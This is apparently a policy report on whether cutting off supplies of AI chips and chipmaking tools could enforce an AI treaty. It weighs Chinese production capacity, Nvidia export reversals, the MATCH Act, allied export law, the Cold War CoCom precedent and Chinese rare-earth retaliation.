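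Low yields also raise the cost of each working chip. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 80 chips, each working chip costs about $210 at a 60 percent yield. At 20 percent it costs $625, before counting the extra templates and machine time. A government in an AI race could easily afford that. Production capacity is the greater problem, because at the lower yield the fab needs three times as many wafers and machine hours to make the same number of working chips.

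### High-bandwidth memory

China's main memory maker, CXMT, plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, the memory used in many recent AI chips, by the end of 2026. About 20 to 30 percent of the HBM3E chips it makes are usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed people (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, The Standard). CXMT would therefore have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and Samsung is already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

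CXMT earned 10 percent of the world's revenue from ordinary computer memory in the second quarter of 2026, but HBM is harder because the maker has to stack eight or 12 memory chips and connect them with tiny vertical wires. If each layer had a 90 percent chance of working, only 43 percent of eight-layer stacks and 28 percent of 12-layer stacks would work. Makers reduce these losses by testing chips before stacking them, but they can't test the connections beforehand.

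Chinese chip designers still pay several times the normal price for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs have risen. Huawei's increase suggests that its HBM stockpile is smaller than SemiAnalysis estimated, or that the company is saving what is left.

CXMT may close part of this gap fairly soon. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing CXMT's samples and could use the memory in commercial products in 2027. Older memory is still good enough for a useful AI chip, so CXMT could weaken a cut-off without catching up with SK Hynix.

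### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, The Standard, 2026). ASML sold an average of 130 a year in 2024 and 2025. Reuters' anonymous source said the Chinese machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

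Even inferior domestic machines could help after a cut-off. Most of the 80 or so lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip need only one exposure. If Chinese machines could handle the less demanding layers, SMIC could save its ageing ASML machines for the rest. Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese fab can do this in volume, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's existing 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines bought before the restrictions.

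China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret state project had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML employees reportedly helped build it, using parts salvaged from older ASML machines and other parts bought second-hand. So the prototype does not yet show that China could build such machines without foreign parts.

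Company announcements are more optimistic. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, which it said had 90 percent domestic components and would be ready for commercial use in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its claimed power as 15 watts, compared with around 250 for ASML's. The light source is also just one part of an EUV machine. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho says such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed an earlier claim in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial EUV production in 2025.

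Outside forecasts agree that EUV will take longer than DUV but differ by several years on both. UBS's estimates are in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The others are in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
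| Dylan Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre production at scale in the mid-2030s | 5-nanometre production at scale in the late 2030s |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. ASML had extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but TSMC did not use EUV for 5-nanometre production until 2020. The AI Futures Project counts only large-scale commercial chipmaking as success, which is the right test for an AI programme that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

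Its forecast matches China's best machine, a 28-nanometre DUV prototype from 2025, to ASML's machines of 2007 and adds the time that ASML and TSMC took from there. ASML needed eight more years to build a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took another three to bring such chips into production, which would bring China to 2033–2036. For EUV, the same method gives 2037–2039. A second method, which starts from the beginning of each country's research, gives wider ranges of 2032–2038 for DUV and 2038–2044 for EUV.

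These dates are based only on ASML's history, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, can steal designs and hire experienced engineers, and may have powerful AI to help with research. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of which led their fields before EUV existed. Chinese makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, supply less than 1 percent of the country's needs even for the main types of DUV lithography. Japan could therefore stop a Chinese-built machine from printing by withholding photoresist.

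If the forecast is right, China would be learning to do without ASML during Plan A's pause in the late 2030s. By the end of that pause, a cut-off would be a much weaker threat than it is now.

### Other tools, design software and packaging

Chinese toolmakers have done better in etching, cleaning and depositing films. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies before the 2022 controls. TrendForce, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories filled mostly with Chinese tools. This shift is stronger evidence of progress than the product lists in state media, because a chipmaker loses money if its tools don't work.

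But China still buys a lot of chipmaking equipment abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned $19 billion there in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to reach $44.3 billion in 2026, so those three companies alone may account for around two-fifths of the market. Some of that revenue comes from older product lines, which matter little for AI. But Zhao's idle machines show how one missing tool can hold up an advanced production line.

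Design software is harder to judge. China has more than 100 companies developing it, according to TrendForce, but a group of Chinese industry leaders wrote in early 2026 that it remained one of the country's three weak points, along with silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment. Having so many companies may mean the effort is scattered. A cut-off would probably take effect slowly, because engineers could keep using the copies they have, with or without a licence. They would lose updates and support, which matter most when a fab introduces a new process.

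Packaging seems to be the least serious obstacle. Global Times cites a Chinese company's claim to have developed advanced 2.5D and 3D packaging, but that isn't evidence of high-volume production. Huawei's sales are better evidence, since every 910C needs advanced packaging and Huawei has sold hundreds of thousands of them. But packaging firms can't make up for a lack of dies or memory.

### The output that stops the stock from shrinking

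The state in the earlier example, which has 100,000 chips and loses 10 percent of them each year, could offset those losses by making its own. If it makes *O* chips a year and a share *d* of its stock *S* fails, the stock next year is (1 − *d*)*S* + *O*. The stock stops shrinking when *O* = *dS*, which for 100,000 chips means making 10,000 a year. If output stays constant, the stock eventually settles at *O*/*d*.

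| Home output a year | Stock after 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81,000 | 59,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 90,500 | 79,500 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 119,000 | 141,000 | 200,000 |

China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, so at the same failure rate it would need to make 180,000 a year to replace the chips that fail. ChinaTalk's figures imply that one Huawei die provides a little under half an H100-equivalent, so China would need about 380,000 dies a year, or roughly 2,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield. Even if 30 percent of its chips failed each year, it would need only about 6,000 wafers a month, well within Nikkei's estimate of SMIC's capacity. If Huawei meets its 2026 target, it will add up to 760,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the 180,000 needed at the lower failure rate.

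China's stock of chips would therefore probably keep growing after a cut-off, at least while SMIC's imported machines worked and there was enough memory. Replacing the 180,000 H100-equivalents lost each year would take about 1.5 million HBM stacks a year. Huawei's stockpile could cover that for years if SemiAnalysis is right about its size, but meeting the full 2026 target would use 6.4 million stacks a year. How far China could grow beyond replacing its losses would then depend on CXMT's yields.

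Keeping up with rivals is much harder. If the world's stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, a state needs to make (*g* − 1 + *d*)*S* chips a year to keep its share. For China that would be almost 2 million H100-equivalents in a year when the world's stock doubled, and 3.8 million if it tripled, as it did in 2025. Huawei's target would provide about a fifth of the larger amount. Other Chinese designers would add to this, but most of them need the same SMIC capacity. After a cut-off, China would thus fall behind its rivals long before its own stock shrank.

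### Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports

A state can also reduce its exposure by buying less before anyone threatens it. In 2026 Washington was willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld import approval for most of the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

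An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the waiting chips equaled a third of all the AI computing power inside China. Chinese companies clearly wanted them, since by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to avoid depending on American suppliers.

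In 2025, a Chinese government directive against buying Nvidia's weaker H20 left 700,000 of those chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. The 2026 policy was more selective. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running models. That gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers steady customers and reserves the scarce Nvidia chips for training, the work Chinese chips do worst.

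Beijing may have had other motives too, such as protecting Huawei's sales or gaining something to trade in negotiations with Washington. China was also still buying from Nvidia, with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordering more than 3 million of a less powerful graphics card at a total list price of over $35 billion. Chips stored in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory, where foreign suppliers would struggle to recover them after a breach. Depending on who owns them, they could serve as a reserve.

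Still, the episode undermines the idea that a treaty could create a penalty by offering China chips and later taking them away. China may accept only as many chips as it could tolerate losing.

### Whether the threat defeats itself

Critics of export controls argue that they build up the target's own industry. If so, threatening a cut-off could make the cut-off useless. A simple game with invented numbers shows when a state would respond to the threat by building its own chip industry. Suppose a cut-off would cost the state $100 billion if it relied on imports, but only $40 billion if it had its own industry. Building that industry costs $30 billion more than importing. The investment saves $60 billion if the cut-off happens, so it is worth making once the state thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 50 percent.

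If the state expects a 45 percent chance of a cut-off, it keeps importing chips and faces an expected loss of $45 billion. At 60 percent, it builds its own industry, which lowers the expected loss from a cut-off to $24 billion. Even a certain cut-off would then cost it only $40 billion, so a threat credible enough to make the state build its own industry is weaker than a slightly less credible one.

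This reasoning applies more strongly to general export controls than to a penalty for breaking a treaty. A state that intends to comply can expect to keep its supplies, so it has less reason to pay for a duplicate industry. It has more reason if it doubts the suppliers' promises, and China has seen Washington ban chip sales, license them and ban them again. China also began building its own industry long before the current controls. Its leading lithography company, SMEE, dates from 2002, and Beijing announced its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015. The threat of a treaty penalty would probably add little to an effort this large.

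In December 2025, American officials hoped that selling the H200 to China would slow its drive for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's import limits suggest this did not work. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Global Times, which published the article, has an interest in that claim, but the Chinese government's behaviour is consistent with it.

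The best reply to the critics is that effort doesn't guarantee results. In the game, the threat weakens only because the $30 billion investment works. If the investment reduced the damage from a cut-off by just $10 billion, the state would never make it for that reason, even if a cut-off were certain. A government might still spend the money for prestige or in hope of a breakthrough, but the threat would keep most of its force. EUV lithography looks like this second case for now. China's main chip fund plans to invest $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography among its targets, but the country still has no machine that can print a commercial EUV chip. Etching and ordinary memory look more like the original example, since investment there has replaced many imports.

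An actual cut-off could speed up the hard steps by giving the builders of Chinese lithography machines the production data they need to improve them. Chinese fabs have avoided these machines because ASML's give better yields, and in 2023 a Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to use one. The builders therefore lacked that data. Fabs that could no longer buy or service ASML machines would have to accept the Chinese ones, along with several years of poor yields.

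Any supplier advantage is also temporary. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few countries' control of chipmaking can support AI treaties is getting shorter. Monitoring devices built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. If the parties waited for those devices before signing, the penalty would be delayed too.

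### States with no chip industry

A state without chip factories has no domestic production to replace chips that fail. Buying one missing machine would not be enough to start production, because the state would need design teams, fabs, memory, packaging and trained engineers all at once. China's experience suggests that this takes a long time. SMEE built its first machine using an early form of DUV light nine years after it was founded, and it still sells very few of its more advanced machines.

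In the game, such a state would gain almost nothing by investing in a chip industry, so even a very credible threat would not weaken over time by driving the state to build one. The state would do better to stockpile chips or find another seller. China is the obvious candidate, but its own companies are competing for SMIC's output and have few AI chips to spare. If SMIC reached 100,000 advanced wafers a month, with enough memory to match, China could supply small states that the others had cut off, and the threat would weaken even against countries that can't make chips.

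## Whether supplier states would act together after the treaty ends

A supply cut-off would outlast the treaty only if each supplier state had the legal power to block sales and a reason to keep using it while its own companies lost business.

### What each state can refuse under its own law

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey from early 2025, found that the four supplier states other than the United States can all require licences for chips and chipmaking machines without waiting for an international agreement. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an EU rule that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year under a 1949 trade law. Proof that a state had secretly broken an AI treaty would presumably count as a public security reason.

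The allies have much less power over buyers, services and goods made abroad. The table follows the CSIS survey, updated to show that Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

| State | Listed goods | Named buyers | Services such as maintenance | Goods made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Only through sanctions | Weapons-related work only | No |
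| Japan | Yes | Weapons-related buyers only | Weapons-related work only | No |
| South Korea | Yes | In limited cases | Weapons-related work, plus a law against leaking industrial technology | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | In limited cases, including Huawei and SMIC | Weapons-related work, plus separate limits on helping China's chip industry | No |

Companies can get around their own government's export controls by producing abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A toolmaker whose government had cut off a treaty violator could try to keep supplying it from a third country.

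Governments could not close such gaps quickly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on common lists of sensitive exports. Adding an item requires consensus among the members, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out measures directed against a particular state, and a penalty for breaking a treaty would be such a measure.

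The allies moved slowly in 2023, and not for lack of legal power. The United States introduced its controls in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments announced theirs the following March. Japan began enforcing in July and the Netherlands in September, nine and 11 months after the US controls. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up, importing $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A response this slow would use up most or all of Gan's response window of roughly seven to 12 months.

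### How far Washington can reach

The US foreign direct product rule, which applies to sales between foreign companies, could make up for many of the powers that allies lack. A December 2024 update extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American tools, a category that CSIS says includes effectively every chip on earth. The update also restricted high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms ship from South Korea. The rule exempts some allies that run their own controls, but Washington could withdraw those exemptions. In theory, the United States could therefore impose almost the whole cut-off by itself.

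Enforcing export controls on foreign toolmakers would be harder. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists what Washington could do to one that disobeyed: fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. But cutting off ASML would also deprive TSMC, Samsung and Intel of machines they depend on. Because nobody can replace ASML, the threat is much less believable against it than against a distributor or a small parts maker.

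The United States has persuaded the Dutch to withhold advanced chipmaking machines from China. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, tells the story to argue that presidents negotiate better without instructions from Congress. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, the Dutch have kept EUV machines from China since 2019, through changes of government in the Netherlands and the United States and with no treaty requiring it.

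How long a joint refusal survives also depends on whether the suppliers can replace one another. Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of keeping its ban for another year and decides independently. After three years, the chance that any particular government still refuses is 0.9³, or 73 percent. South Korean and American companies can each supply high-bandwidth memory, so a ban on it holds only if both governments still refuse. The chance of that is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent. An Nvidia chip needs both an American designer and a Taiwanese factory, so either government can block its sale. The chance that at least one of them still refuses is 93 percent.

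Supplier governments' decisions are linked. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, but sales to China went ahead once Washington approved them. If the other governments mostly follow the United States, the chance of cutting off any product depends mainly on how steady American policy is.

### Washington's reversals on Nvidia's chips

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since 2025. In April of that year the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. About three months later, in July, the administration promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

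In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips.

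The chips also faced a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. If the tariff had applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised $600 million. A government that collects money from each sale has an extra reason to let sales continue, even after a treaty collapses.

The next change came from Nvidia itself, which announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting licensed shipments. Republic World reports that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing was already holding up most H200 imports, so Nvidia may have stopped because its customers could not take delivery. The halt is therefore weak evidence that a supplier would give up willing buyers on principle.

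Both of the US government's reversals concerned chips below the best. It has not opened sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them out. This suggests that after a collapse the United States would probably keep refusing to sell its best chips and bargain over the rest. Any resulting sales would still help a violator, since enough older chips can train a strong model.

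Exporters would also influence the decision. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied Congress to drop a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied on his behalf. In testimony covered by WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board. Companies with this much access could lobby to sell to their Chinese customers again as soon as the treaty ended.

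### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would make controls on chipmaking machines harder to reverse by writing them into law, and would push allies to adopt the same ones. Under the Senate text, officials would first list the machines and Chinese factories to control, then negotiate with each ally that makes such machines. They would have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to certify either that the ally had matched the American rules or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's machines.

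The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. It would have the Bureau write directly to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for ignoring them. So even a law written to hurry the allies would give them that long, and nearly all of that time would fall inside Gan's response window.

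Servicing is the most contested part. ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain machines in China's advanced factories, and ChinaTalk reports that this work can bring in up to 25 percent of a company's income. The Senate bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training, and would have officials refuse licences for it as a matter of policy. ChinaTalk doubts that the administration would enforce the act beyond the minimum, partly because the text leaves it unclear whether independent makers of lasers and other parts could keep supplying Chinese factories.

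Under both versions of the act, if an ally adopts controls matching the American ones and later weakens them, the United States must reimpose its own controls on that ally's goods within 60 days of determining that this has happened. After a treaty collapsed, an ally tempted by Chinese orders would therefore gain little by being the first to relax its controls. The rule doesn't bind the United States in the same way, since Congress can repeal the act, but a president could no longer lift the controls alone, as Trump did with the H20.

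The House version would expire after five years. If it became law in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, before the pause that Plan A schedules for 2035. The Senate bill as introduced has no expiry date, but a permanent ban would leave the suppliers no machines to take away after a breach, unless Congress first relaxed the law.

#### Dutch and European opposition

The Dutch government calls the act's reach beyond American borders unacceptable and wants to decide on licences case by case. The Dutch also have money at stake. IO+ reports that China provided 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected a full servicing ban to cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, but Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron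 depend on China even more.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a POLITICO report. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* adds that France's trade minister promised a European response if the MATCH Act hurt companies such as ASML. The Dutch parliament then took the unusual step of writing to Congress itself, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

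Most of these objections concern who decides and what it costs. None of the European governments has proposed selling China EUV machines. They might well agree to a harsh cut-off after confirming a breach themselves, but still resist one that the United States ordered.

#### Where the bill stands

The act became much more likely to pass in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the past half century. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Negotiators had softened the section on servicing, so companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. They had not yet released the final text. Hindustan Times gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches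 the House version.

The same package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, where the November 2026 rule on remote access already applies. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a tracking mechanism.

### Pax Silica and CoCom

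The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group that includes several chip-supplying countries. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea signed the founding declaration, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch without signing. Members promise to reduce their dependence on unreliable sources, invest together and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement with no penalties, and it does not commit anyone to refuse a sale. The group could help officials plan a cut-off and replace materials that China might withhold, but it gives members no legal reason to maintain a ban once their exporters complain.

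A much older precedent for suppliers acting together is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994. It restricted Western sales of strategic goods to the Soviet Union and its allies, and later to communist China. By the end it had 17 members, including the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods and enforced them under their own laws. Its 44 years of operation are the best evidence that supplier states can keep denying technology to a rival without a formal obligation to do so.

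American pressure helped hold CoCom together. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe was then still rebuilding after the war and relied on American troops. The Netherlands and Japan still depend on American security guarantees, but they are now rich and sell chipmaking machines that the United States cannot make.

Members also stopped acting together on trade they considered harmless. From 1952 CoCom applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the business and dropped the extra restrictions on its own in 1957, and most other members soon did the same.

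The dispute closest to the MATCH Act came in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. He extended American controls to foreign subsidiaries and to firms using American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures in November, five months after extending them. European leaders refused to let Washington decide what their companies could sell, even though they had no sympathy for Moscow and the Soviet-backed crackdown in Poland that had prompted the sanctions was not in doubt.

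Companies also evaded CoCom's export controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computers that ran them. The companies lied on the export documents. American officials believed that the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The first sale was worth only about $17 million, and the other CoCom members learned of it only when a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal came forward. ASML's machines would be much harder to ship in secret, because each fills a large room and needs a team of engineers to install it. Smaller parts and memory chips would be easier to hide.

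The Cold War precedent is therefore better evidence that supplier states could refuse to sell the most sensitive goods for a long time than that they could maintain a complete embargo. CoCom's members also faced a rival with tanks in the middle of Europe. Dutch voters would see an AI programme in China as a more distant threat, at least until it produced something alarming.

### Chinese retaliation

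A violator could punish any government that joined the cut-off. China has been building the legal means to do so, with at least five economic security laws since 2020 by CSIS's count. These laws let Beijing restrict named foreign companies and control goods made outside China, powers that most allied supplier states lack. A 2021 anti-sanctions law lets officials act against those who help carry out foreign measures, and decrees issued in 2026 added penalties for companies that comply with foreign sanctions. During a cut-off, a toolmaker with staff and customers in China might be unable to obey both Chinese and American law.

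China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and the precise motors inside chipmaking machines. Chinese plants refine about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and car factories in Europe, Japan and the United States soon ran short of magnets.

A larger confrontation followed that autumn, when Washington extended its Entity List controls on 29 September to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced that it would require licences for many foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China also paused its ban on selling gallium to American buyers. Amuse on X cites the American concession as proof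 of what a negotiable export rule can obtain. The concession is a less welcome sign for a treaty penalty, because the world's strongest supplier state agreed to suspend a new control about a month after imposing it.

The Netherlands gave way in a similar dispute at almost the same time. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner that makes simple chips for cars. The economics minister said he feared that its chief executive was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run out, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

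The dispute began over the management of one company, not export controls, and a Dutch court had separately suspended the chief executive. The Dutch government also had reason to step back once China began allowing chip exports again. Even so, China's hold on parts that cost a few cents each had put more pressure on a supplier state than its protests over EUV machines ever did. A government that joined a cut-off would have to expect shortages in industries unrelated to AI.

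Retaliation would work best against one supplier at a time. China could stop selling rare earths to the Netherlands while offering Japan normal trade, and each government would wonder whether the others were about to settle. Stockpiling the materials most exposed to retaliation would reduce this risk, but the suppliers would have to do it before the breach.

### Would a breach unite the suppliers or free them to sell?

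A proven breach could bring the supplier states together by settling a disagreement between the Dutch and the Americans over how dangerous China's chip industry is and how much to sacrifice to hold it back. If inspectors found a secret training programme, both governments would have the same evidence, and the renewed AI race would give them a selfish reason to act on it. Intelligence helped to change Dutch policy on EUV in the same way.

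The clearest example of suppliers uniting over a flagrant violation is their response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was a very small customer. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The invasion was also public, and evidence of a hidden data centre would not be. Governments would have to accept partly on trust that it existed, and the accused state would deny it. Even a formal finding might not settle the matter, since Russia and China rejected the UN sanctions restored on Iran in 2025.

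The recent politics of the MATCH Act also offer some support. Bills to restrict chip sales had stalled for more than a year when Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a Chinese executive whom American officials linked to a spy agency. Huang denies that the relationship compromised national security. Three weeks later, the last committee chairman approved all three measures. The bills were ready and had support in both parties, so the scandal only sped them up. But it did move Congress by making China's access to chips look dangerous, and proof of a broken AI treaty would be a much bigger shock.

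Suppliers might instead act separately, because the treaty's collapse would release them from their promise not to sell to outsiders. Their companies could also point to competitors who were already selling. The H20 and H200 decisions show how quickly a government can go from refusing sales to allowing them for a fee. The delays of 2023 show that even willing allies may keep selling for most of a year, and the Nexperia dispute shows how soon they may want to settle. Suppliers might also disagree about who ended the treaty. If Washington withdrew first and published its evidence later, European governments could treat the collapse as a quarrel between two racing powers and keep trading with both.

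The revenue motive is weaker for AI chips than for chipmaking machines. In a renewed race, American companies would want every processor TSMC could make, so a chip for the violator would often mean one fewer for a customer at home. The H200 rule already protected American buyers from losing chips this way. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Toolmakers have more to lose, because Chinese orders fund part of the research that keeps them ahead. Their governments also have to consider consumers. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and Hindustan Times warns that supply would tighten if Chinese factories could not get new DUV machines.

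The main evidence that supplier states would act together is that they adopted all their existing controls without a treaty. The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines to China, the American ban on selling it the best AI chips and the Japanese licensing rules for chipmaking equipment rest on national law and rivalry with China, both of which would outlast an AI agreement. But a penalty would have to go beyond these controls, and the allies have resisted the main options, ending servicing and stopping sales of older machines, for years. After a proven breach, they would probably agree to some of these steps. It would be much harder to maintain that agreement for several years in the face of Chinese retaliation and with toolmakers losing a fifth of their sales.

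If the United States were the violator, the other four suppliers would struggle to cut it off. None of them has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so each could refuse only its own exports. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing it. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's EUV machines, but ASML makes a vital part of them, the light source, at its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego.

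## How the nuclear case differs

Exporting states have withheld nuclear technology from particular countries for half a century, and India, North Korea and Iran all continued their nuclear programmes after being cut off. This record is weaker evidence against a chip penalty than it looks, because a finished nuclear weapon needs almost nothing from abroad, while an AI programme needs a steady supply of new chips to keep up with its rivals.

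*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats AI chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. The amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb, and export controls can restrict both. The comparison is useful for deciding what to control, but less useful for predicting what happens after a cut-off. AI chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because neither is used up in making its product. Enriched uranium is more like a trained model, because each is the product.

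| | Nuclear weapons | Leading AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of each controlled item | 6 to 59 | 1 to 3 at many steps |
| Useful life of the finished product | Decades | Overtaken within months or a few years |
| Supply needed to use it | Almost none | Chips and electricity for every running copy |
| Civilian buyers of the controlled goods | Operators of about 440 power reactors, and some factories | Most large companies |
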